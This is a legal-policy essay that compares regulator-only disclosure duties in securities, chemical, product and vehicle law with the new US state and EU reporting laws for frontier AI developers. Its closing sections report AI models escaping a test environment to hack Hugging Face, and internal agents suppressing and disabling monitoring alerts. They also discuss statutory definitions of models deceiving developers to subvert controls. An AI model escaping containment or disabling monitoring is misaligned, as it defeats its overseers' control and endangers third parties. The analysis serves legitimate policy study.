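### Filings since Macquarie

There seems to be no published study yet of how companies' filings have changed since the Supreme Court decided *Macquarie* in April 2024. Lawyers, including Partida, have written a great deal about the decision, but their articles analyse the doctrine and do not measure what companies disclose. A study may be under way, and academic journals are slow to publish.

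In the meantime, the earlier rulings are an imperfect guide. *Morrison* reduced the number of people who could sue, whatever the company had done. The Ninth Circuit's ruling made any kind of fraud harder to plead. *Macquarie* removed only suits over complete silence, so companies can still be sued for misleading statements. In theory, that should encourage silence more than an equal cut in both kinds of suit would, because it lowers the legal risk of silence without lowering the risk of making misleading statements. In practice, few complaints had relied on Item 303 alone, so *Macquarie* may have removed few suits.

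Because the appeals courts had disagreed, *Macquarie* should have changed the incentives mainly for companies that expected suits in New York, so researchers can compare them with companies that expected suits in California. A study could collect companies from both groups that announced a large, foreseeable loss and check whether the MD&A had mentioned its cause in the preceding year. If the New York companies warned less often after April 2024 and the California companies did not change, the decision would be the likely reason.

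The results will be harder to interpret because the SEC's caseload has been falling over the same period, and because a company in New York may respond differently from one in California for reasons unrelated to the courts. The study would also miss every hidden trend that has not yet caused a loss. Companies that stopped mentioning a danger in 2024 may not have to announce its cost until 2030.

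## Reporting duties written for regulators alone to enforce

Legislators, agencies and courts have ruled out private damages suits over several other reporting duties, in some cases decades before *Macquarie*. Some protect investors, while others protect people who buy a product or live near a factory, whose position is much like that of the people below the mining company's dam.

### Warnings for favoured analysts

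Before 2000, a chief financial officer could tell a few favoured analysts that the quarter looked weak before telling the public. The SEC banned this in August 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, in the release *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*. If a company gives material nonpublic information to someone such as an analyst or a fund manager, it must also make the information public. According to the text in Deloitte's *Regulation FD*, it must do so simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not.

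Companies feared that careless remarks would bring class actions, so the SEC adopted Rule 102 of Regulation FD. Under the rule, as quoted in FindLaw's *No effect on antifraud liability*, failing to make a public disclosure "required solely by" Regulation FD does not violate Rule 10b-5. The rule binds the SEC as well as investors, so the agency charges these failures as reporting violations instead of fraud.

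Regulation FD does not apply when a company stays completely silent. The mining company could keep the engineers' report to itself without breaching the regulation, which would apply only if someone told an analyst about the dam. A breach therefore always has a witness outside the company. In early 2016, AT&T was selling fewer new phones than analysts expected, and three of its executives called about 20 analyst firms, one at a time, to get them to lower their revenue forecasts. The SEC sued in 2021, and AT&T settled in December 2022 for $6.25 million, the largest penalty in the regulation's history.

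The SEC has had more trouble policing hints. In 2003 the finance chief of Siebel Systems, a software company, sounded more upbeat at a private dinner and a private meeting with investors than the chief executive had in public, and some of the listeners bought shares. A New York judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2005. Mondaq (2005) quotes his warning that "excessively scrutinizing vague general comments" could discourage companies from disclosing material information at all. Fisch and Kyung (2020) object that the court considered the finance chief's literal words but not his positive spin, although managers can also convey information through tone and gesture.

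After that defeat the SEC brought few cases. ThinkAdvisor's *Should SEC Resurrect Broad Punishments for Companies That Talk to Analysts* (2019) describes a $200,000 settlement with a Florida drug company in August 2019 as the first in a long time. In 2024 the SEC charged the betting company DraftKings after a public relations firm posted news about DraftKings' growth on the chief executive's personal social media accounts. Sakowitz, Semon and Jenkins (2024), in *SEC Charges Public Company with Regulation FD Violation*, saw a trend towards more enforcement, but they wrote before the SEC's caseload collapsed.

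Companies nevertheless seem to have changed their behaviour. Gintschel and Markov found in 2004 that share prices moved 28 percent less in response to analysts' forecasts and recommendations after the regulation took effect, which suggests that analysts had lost some of their private information. The change was not complete. Solomon and Soltes, who obtained one listed company's records of its private meetings with investors, reported in 2015 that hedge funds made better trades after meeting its managers. Such meetings are legal if nobody reveals material information, but only those present know whether anyone did.

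### Hacked companies and the four-day deadline

The SEC's cybersecurity rule (SEC, 2023) added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which requires a company to report a material cyber incident within four business days. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains that the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". A company that investigates for four weeks and then files on time has complied unless the SEC can show that four weeks was too long.

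JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* describes the item's partial protection for companies that file late. Filing late does not in itself violate Rule 10b-5, and the company can still use Form S-3, the short registration form for selling new securities. The protection does not cover insiders who trade on the news before it is public. Since *Macquarie*, this protection has mattered less, though investors can still sue if the company told customers that its systems were secure when it knew that someone had broken in.

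Hackers may themselves report a company that fails to disclose an attack. In November 2023 a ransomware gang said it had broken into MeridianLink, a California company that makes software for lenders, and complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had not reported the attack. The new reporting item did not take effect until December, but the gang had an obvious reason to complain, because threatening to involve the regulator helps extort money. Customers may also learn of an attack, since state laws generally require companies to notify people whose data was stolen.

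Publicity can also do harm, for example by alerting other hackers to an unrepaired weakness. The U.S. Attorney General can therefore delay a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, according to JD Supra. A company that lacks some of the required details can file on time and add them later, which makes it easier to insist on a short deadline.

### Australia's climate reports

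Australia has tried something closer to a controlled reduction in private lawsuits. Its largest companies must publish climate-related sustainability reports for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025, and smaller ones follow in stages. Because climate predictions are uncertain, two sides argued before the law took shape over whether companies needed protection from liability.

The AICD (2023), which represents Australian company directors, published advice that many directors would struggle to show reasonable grounds for such predictions and would have few defences if sued. Barristers advising a group of climate-conscious investors disagreed in IGCC's *Advice on ISSB Draft Standards* (2023). They argued that the risk of liability would make companies improve their reports, and that a safe harbor would remove that risk.

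Parliament's compromise, reproduced in AustLII's *Limited immunity for statements in new sustainability reporting*, temporarily allows only criminal actions and actions by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, over a "protected statement". According to BDO's *Limited immunity provisions extended for voluntary sustainability reporting* (2025), the immunity covers any climate statement about the future in reports for financial years that began in 2025. For years that begin up to the end of 2027, it covers only three subjects: emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, plans for moving to a low-carbon economy, and scenario analysis, which assesses how the company would fare under different climate conditions. A company that repeats a protected statement elsewhere keeps the immunity only if another federal law requires the repetition, so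 repeating one on a slide for investors could still lead to a suit.

Without suing, ASIC can direct a company to explain a statement, produce evidence for it or publish a correction. This is a faster remedy than any the SEC used against Sony or General Electric.

ASIC had received 259 of the first reports by 6 May 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *ASIC flags six compliance gaps in Australia's first mandatory sustainability reports*). Finity, a consultancy, reviewed 26 of the reports and found that 24 companies had gone beyond the minimum scenario analysis, but that the detailed findings rarely appeared (Eco News, 2026, *Australia’s first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds*). Investors could not have sued over those findings if the companies had published them.

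ASIC also compared the reports with the companies' earlier statements. According to Mondaq's *ASIC’s Early Insights From The First Wave Of Sustainability Reports* (2026), some companies had told the stock exchange about damage from extreme weather but did not identify similar risks in their climate reports. Others added disclaimers suggesting that readers should not rely on the report, and ASIC thought these might be misleading. In September, after reviewing 40 reports, ASIC found that their quality had improved but that statements about the future still lagged, according to *Insurers face gaps in climate metrics* (Cueto, 2026).

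The first results therefore give little support to the idea that companies will disclose freely once private suits are barred. They do not show that the immunity failed, since the companies might have written even less without it. Most also had little to gain from it, because 225 of the 259 reports came from unlisted companies, which seldom face shareholder class actions. A better test will come when the immunity ends and companies have to decide whether to cut what they have been publishing.

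### When the regulator has to prove fault

Australia has made another disclosure duty harder to enforce. Its listed companies must promptly tell the market anything that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on the price of their securities. Until 2020, ASIC and investors could win a civil case over a breach without proving fault. The government then changed the law, temporarily during the pandemic and permanently in August 2021, so that both must prove the company knew the information was material, or was reckless or negligent about it.

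Kevin Lewis, a former chief compliance officer of the Australian stock exchange, reviewed the change in the Australian Treasury's *Report of the independent review of the changes* (2024). He found that the government wanted to stop opportunistic class actions but never explained why it also made ASIC's cases harder. ASIC told him that it now needed admissible evidence of what a company had thought about materiality, which made investigations slower and less certain. It was also less willing to issue infringement notices, which are fines of up to A$100,000 that it can impose without proving fault. If a company refuses to pay one, ASIC must be ready to sue.

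Having to prove negligence seems to have had little effect on class actions. The lawyers who bring them and the directors' institute that dislikes them agreed that negligence is easy to prove, because a company that had plainly important information and kept quiet was almost certainly careless. The number of securities class actions fell from 22 in the 2018 financial year to 8 in 2021, then rose to 14 in 2023. Four submissions to Lewis each drew a different conclusion from these figures. Lewis drew none, and warned that two years was too short to judge most of the effects.

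Lewis recommended dropping the fault requirement for ASIC and keeping it for private plaintiffs. The government agreed in August 2024 (Australian Treasury, *Government response to the report of the independent review*, 2024), but it does not appear to have changed the law yet. American law already makes a similar distinction between the SEC and investors.

ASIC's main case against Nuix, a software company, would have failed even under an easier test, because the judge's reasons for dismissing it did not depend on fault. Nuix listed in December 2020 and twice reaffirmed its revenue forecast before cutting it in April 2021. The Federal Court dismissed ASIC's claims in April 2026. Mallesons' *ASIC loses round one against Nuix but appeal and class action remain* (2026) reports that the judge found the forecasts reasonable and excused Nuix from disclosing newer internal figures because they were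 only drafts. He also endorsed the stock exchange's guidance that a company can normally treat a gap of 5 percent or less between its earnings and its forecast as immaterial. ASIC has appealed (ASIC, 2026).

The regulator lost another continuous disclosure case in 2026, against the food company Noumi, although the court did find other breaches, as the regulator reported in *Federal Court finds former Noumi CEO breached directors' duties*. The same year, investors in the pallet-hire company Brambles won the first shareholder class action that an Australian court has decided in investors' favour, according to *ASIC v Nuix* (Boardman, 2026). The two cases are not directly comparable, because the Brambles claim concerned forecasts from 2016 and 2017, before the fault requirement existed. Even so, the results cast some doubt on the assumption that a regulator will bring the stronger cases.

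### Chemicals: ten thousand studies and one blood test

Unlike securities law, the safety duties require a company to report dangers that threaten other people, whether or not they will cost the company anything. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Citizens can ask a court to stop a violation of the act, but only the government can obtain penalties, and the act gives injured people no claim for damages.

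The EPA's guidance fills two of the gaps in Item 303. The agency treats a company as having information once an employee who can appreciate its significance has it, even if head office has never seen it. For effects as serious as cancer or birth defects, the agency gives little weight to how many people have been exposed. A severe harm can therefore make up for a low probability, roughly as in *Basic*.

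Companies still withheld a great deal. In February 1991 the EPA offered them a deal under which they would search their files, hand over anything they should have reported, and pay a fixed sum for each study, up to $1 million per company. About 120 companies took part. They turned over more than 10,000 studies and reports and paid about $22 million in total, or roughly $2,000 per document.

For 15 years, a duty that only a regulator enforced failed to bring in thousands of documents, which companies then submitted under a limited amnesty in return for small fines. Some of the documents were probably trivial, because a company that had reached the $1 million limit could add every doubtful study without paying more. The arrangement made sense for the EPA, which wanted the information more than the fines, though it then had to read all the documents.

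Companies did not report everything under the amnesty. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 a blood test showed that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and DuPont later learned that PFOA had reached public drinking water nearby. The company reported neither fact to the EPA, during the amnesty or after it.

The EPA learned what was in DuPont's internal documents from a farmer's lawyer. Wilbur Tennant, whose cattle had been dying beside a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the documents through the suit and in 2001 sent the EPA a long letter with many of them attached. The agency brought its own case in 2004. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.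 The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

The act allowed much larger penalties, up to $25,000 for each day of a violation for most of this period, so hiding one study for 20 years could in principle have cost more than $180 million. The SEC has no comparable daily penalty for an annual report. Meanwhile, people who had drunk the water sued over their illnesses, and in 2017 DuPont and its spinoff Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims, about 40 times what the EPA had obtained.

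### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a product that has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The act lets people sue when a company knowingly breaks one of the commission's safety rules and injures them. Some injured customers argued that this right covered a failure to report. In *Drake v. Honeywell* (1986), the federal appeals court in St. Louis rejected that argument, and other appeals courts followed it.

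The commission's regulations normally allow five working days for information to get from an employee who can appreciate its significance to the chief executive, after which the company cannot plead ignorance. Under another section of the act, a manufacturer must report, regardless of its own judgement, if three lawsuits alleging death or grievous injury from the same model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiffs within a set two-year period. This trigger depends on private suits, even though nobody can sue over the missing report.

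To make companies less afraid to report hazards, the law lets them report one while denying that it exists, and it restricts what the commission may publish about a named product. The drawback of this restriction is that when a report is confidential, the regulator learns of the possible hazard but the people using the product do not.

The commission often deals with late reports. Peloton, which sells exercise machines, began hearing in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling in people, pets and objects. By the time it reported the problem in 2021, it knew of more than 150 such incidents, including the death of a child. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19 million, most of it for the delay. The government can also prosecute. Two executives who had sold dehumidifiers that caught fire were convicted of failing to report the danger, the first such convictions of individuals under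 the act, and in 2025 a judge sentenced them to more than three years in prison. A finance chief who leaves a trend out of the MD&A by honest mistake risks no comparable punishment, and in practice most who do it deliberately don't either.

### Vehicles: the claims Honda did not count

After Firestone tyres on Ford's Explorer failed and killed more than 200 people, Congress in 2000 ordered vehicle makers to send early-warning data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Every quarter, manufacturers must report each claim or notice alleging that one of their vehicles caused a death or injury, along with counts of warranty repairs, complaints and field reports. Courts have held that the underlying safety statute gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

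This duty should be easier to obey and check than Item 303, since the company only has to count. Yet between 2003 and 2014 Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury, more than it reported. Honda blamed data entry and coding errors and an overly narrow reading of what counted as a notice. Eight of the missing claims involved Takata airbags whose inflators had burst and sprayed metal at the occupants, the defect that led to the largest recall in American history.

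In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million in two penalties of $35 million, one for failing to report claims and the other for failing to report warranty data. Each was the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Congress raised the limit to $105 million later that year. Fiat Chrysler also paid $70 million, in December 2015, for similar failures.

In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that NHTSA did not verify the early-warning data and lacked the statistical expertise to use it well. A quarterly total doesn't show whether claims are missing. But most of Honda's claimants had written letters or hired lawyers, so NHTSA would probably have found the gap within a year or two if it had compared a sample of court files with Honda's reports.

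### Deadlines, amnesties and other people's evidence

A deadline helps a regulator only if the company cannot choose when it begins.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Known trends (Item 303) | The end of the year or quarter | 60 days for the largest companies' annual reports, 40 for their quarterly ones |
| Accidental disclosure (Regulation FD) | A senior official learns of it | 24 hours, or until trading next opens in New York if that is later |
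| Cyber incidents | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days |
| Chemical risks | The company obtains the information | 30 days |
| Consumer product hazards | The company obtains the information, or finishes an investigation of normally up to ten working days | 24 hours |
| Vehicle defects | The manufacturer determines that a defect exists | Five working days |
| Vehicle early-warning data | The end of the quarter | 60 days |

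If a reporting deadline starts only when a company decides that it has a defect, a slow decision can delay the report for years. Some General Motors engineers knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but the company did not formally decide that it had a safety defect until 2014. It then paid the maximum penalty of $35 million for reporting late. A fund that GM set up attributed 124 deaths to the switch. Deadlines that run from when the company gets the information, or that fall on set dates, avoid this problem, though DuPont and Honda missed such deadlines by years. A fixed deadline mainly makes a breach easy to prove once somebody has found it.

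The amnesty has the best record of the devices here for getting old facts out of companies' files, because it gave managers who had inherited someone else's failure to report a reason to disclose it. Confessing cost less than running a small risk of a large penalty. An amnesty probably works best once, because companies that expect another in ten years have a reason to wait for it.

Information from outsiders did more than either, and much of it came from people suing over something else. Tennant was suing over his cattle. GM's switch came to light after the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, sued the company, and their lawyer's engineer discovered that GM had changed the part without changing its number. Neither family could have sued over the missing report to the regulator, but both could sue over the harm and demand documents.

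Regulators cannot rely on private lawyers to inform them of risks. Some lawyers for Firestone's victims had spotted the pattern of tyre failures by 1996 but did not tell NHTSA, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would damage their cases. Many settlements also forbid the victims to talk.

The safety duties are weaker evidence for public-only enforcement than they appear. An injured person can still sue over the product, and those suits do part of the regulator's job by uncovering hidden documents and by costing the company far more than the penalty for hiding them. An investor in a company that has said nothing about a trend has no separate claim like this. Even for the safety duties, private suits help only after somebody has been hurt. The people below the weak dam could sue the mining company for every house destroyed, and their lawyers would certainly find the engineers'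 report, but only after the dam had failed.

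## Reporting duties on developers of frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the companies training the most capable AI models to report dangers to the public, whether or not those dangers threaten shareholders. The European Union has similar rules. In the three states, only the attorney general has been able to seek a penalty for a missing report since the laws were passed.

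The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect the same day. Some of its duties do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

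All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The states share one definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

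- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals use one model to run 2,000 separate frauds that cost victims $1 million each. The losses total $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold, and a human directed each one. The definition also excludes harm from information that was already available in similar form elsewhere.

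Under each law, "the loss of value of equity" does not count as property damage. If an accident reduced Anthropic's market value by $500 billion but caused no other harm, it would not be a catastrophe under these laws, though it would clearly be material under securities law. The states have adopted impact materiality with a very high threshold for harm.

The definition also differs from Item 303 on knowledge and probability. A risk only has to be foreseeable, so a developer cannot escape the definition by showing that its managers were unaware of the danger. No state requires the catastrophe to be reasonably likely or sets a minimum probability, so a 1 percent chance can be foreseeable. The requirement that a risk be "material" partly serves as a probability threshold, but none of the statutes defines the term or ties it to investors, so a court would have to decide when a risk of 51 deaths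 is immaterial.

In practice, the reports cover less than the definition does, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made and can leave out any danger it has not assessed. The mining company could avoid disclosure in a similar way when its engineers' report never reached management.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Damage to a country's press, a kind of harm that companies in the Allmendinger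 study almost never disclosed, could qualify as a systemic risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

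### Reports about what might happen

A large frontier developer in California has three forward-looking duties.

The developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

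When a frontier AI developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. Of the duties in the AI laws, this is the closest to Item 303, because it concerns a danger that only the company can see. Developers use their most capable models internally before they release them, for example to write code. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not released. A duty that began at release would not yet have applied to that model.

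The weakness of these duties is that the developer controls most of what it discloses. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for public disclosures. A developer could write a framework with vague thresholds and comply with it easily. It can also choose another "reasonable" schedule for internal-use summaries in place of the three-month one, though in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree.

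A large developer violates these laws if it breaks its own published framework, even if nobody is harmed. This gives developers a reason to promise less, and ambiguous promises are hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

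New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither of the other states requires this. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor is much more likely than a reader of the framework to find a document like the engineers' report on the dam, but the auditor's task is to check whether the developer has complied with the statute, not whether the model is dangerous.

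All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone is not enough, as under Item 303. Pure omissions are less of a problem here than under Rule 10b-5(b), because failing to send a required document is itself a violation.

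In Europe, a signatory to the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, with its risk analysis and its reasons for releasing the model. The code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the AI Act's duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that never leaves the company may fall outside the Act.

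### Reports about what has already happened

Incident reports look backward, and the states again use nearly identical definitions. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
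2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception category covers near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft under these laws, even though it could never get the weights back.

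| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Normal deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Start of the clock** | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | The developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
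| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate rule |

Under the EU code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

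Illinois has the best trigger for the reporting deadline of the three states. General Motors avoided a deadline for years by not formally deciding that a defect existed, and an AI developer could try the same if the clock started only when it reached a decision. New York's rule starts the clock at a decision or at a reasonable belief, but doesn't specify which applies when they fall on different days. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, but a developer that has missed the earlier deadline will argue for the later one.

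The public will see little of this information because California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Officials will instead publish annual reports with anonymised totals, beginning in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one had an incident, but a guess is of little use to a victim's lawyer. By contrast, the SEC's comment letters helped investors because the agency published them with the companies' names.

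#### Would the Hugging Face attack have been reportable?

OpenAI was testing its models in July 2026 when they escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident was probably the most alarming involving AI up to that point, but OpenAI has a decent argument that SB 53 did not require the company to report it. Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception, and the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just Hugging Face, and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes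 deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, so OpenAI could reply that it was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, although a hacking test isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the people running it.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. But another developer that discovered a similar break-in before the victim did might conclude that SB 53 did not require it to tell the state. Under the EU code, a cyberattack of this kind is much closer to an ordinary reportable incident, at least for models that the developer has put on the European market.

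In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This fits the definition better because the agents were doing real work, not being tested. The state would still have to prove that the agents used deceptive techniques and that catastrophic risk materially increased.

### What a violation costs

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

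The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The difference matters under the deterrence formula. If a developer gains $10 million by keeping quiet, as the mining company did with its banks, a $1 million penalty leaves it $9 million better off even if the state catches every violation. With a $600 million fine, the Commission would need to punish only one violation in 60 to offset the same gain. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and an attorney general could count several violations, but California would have to prove ten at the maximum penalty to take away a $10 million gain.

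Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, whatever its revenue. But in all three states, the clause that imposes fines for these violations applies only to *large* frontier developers. If a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a model above the computing threshold and then hides an incident, it breaks the law but owes nothing under that clause. New York and Illinois also fine large developers $1,000 a day for operating without registering, which is a weak deterrent.

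The Commission has more enforcement powers than the attorneys general. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Before fining a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond, so there will probably be no fines to learn from for some time.

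#### Whether anyone else can sue

New York and Illinois expressly state that their laws create no private right of action. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its civil penalty, but it does not mention other private claims and leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. People who have lost money or property to an unlawful practice can sue under it for an injunction and restitution, but not for damages. In 2013 the state's highest court allowed such a suit over a breach of a federal banking law, even though that law gave customers no right to sue, because Congress had not prohibited claims under state law. A customer might therefore argue that a developer's breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice that cost her money. She would have trouble proving the loss, and a court might decide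 that the legislature meant the attorney general to be the only enforcer. The argument would still pose a greater legal risk to a developer than any available to people who live near a data centre in New York.

The EU's AI Act does not itself give injured people a claim for damages, but it allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective actions over violations that harm consumers. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission.

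### Employees who can sue

SB 53 gives one group, "covered employees," a private claim. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can protect her with an injunction during the case and, if she wins, order the developer to pay her legal fees.

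A whistleblower who sues for retaliation is suing over how the company treated her, not over its failure to file a report. Her claim still matters for enforcement because state officials will depend on tips from insiders, as the SEC does.

SB 53 protects from retaliation only those employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to see evidence of such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. SB 53 also does not offer whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so someone who gives up a job at a frontier developer, and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, receives no reward for reporting.

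Illinois prohibits the same retaliation but has no clause on private suits over it. The law's general denial of a private right of action seems to apply, so an employee in Illinois would probably sue under the state's existing Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law already lets workers sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

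### California's suit against OpenAI

California has sued a frontier developer, but apparently not under its frontier AI law. In August 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court.

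The California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had been escaping before the attack, and he counts 80 known incidents in all. Like a plaintiff in a half-truth case, he relies partly on OpenAI's own statements, alleging that its assurances about strict controls and constant oversight were deceptive.

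OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. This reply has some force as a matter of fairness, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on any of these points.

#### Why the older law may be stronger

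Bonta's choice of the Unfair Competition Law makes sense given the definitions in SB 53. He does not have to show that anyone died, that the damage reached $1 billion or that a model deceived its developer. He can also ask for more than a fine. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models and to give up profits from the practices the state is challenging.

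The penalty looks trivial compared with SB 53's. The California Attorney General's Office lists a maximum of $2,500 per violation, so Bonta would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000.

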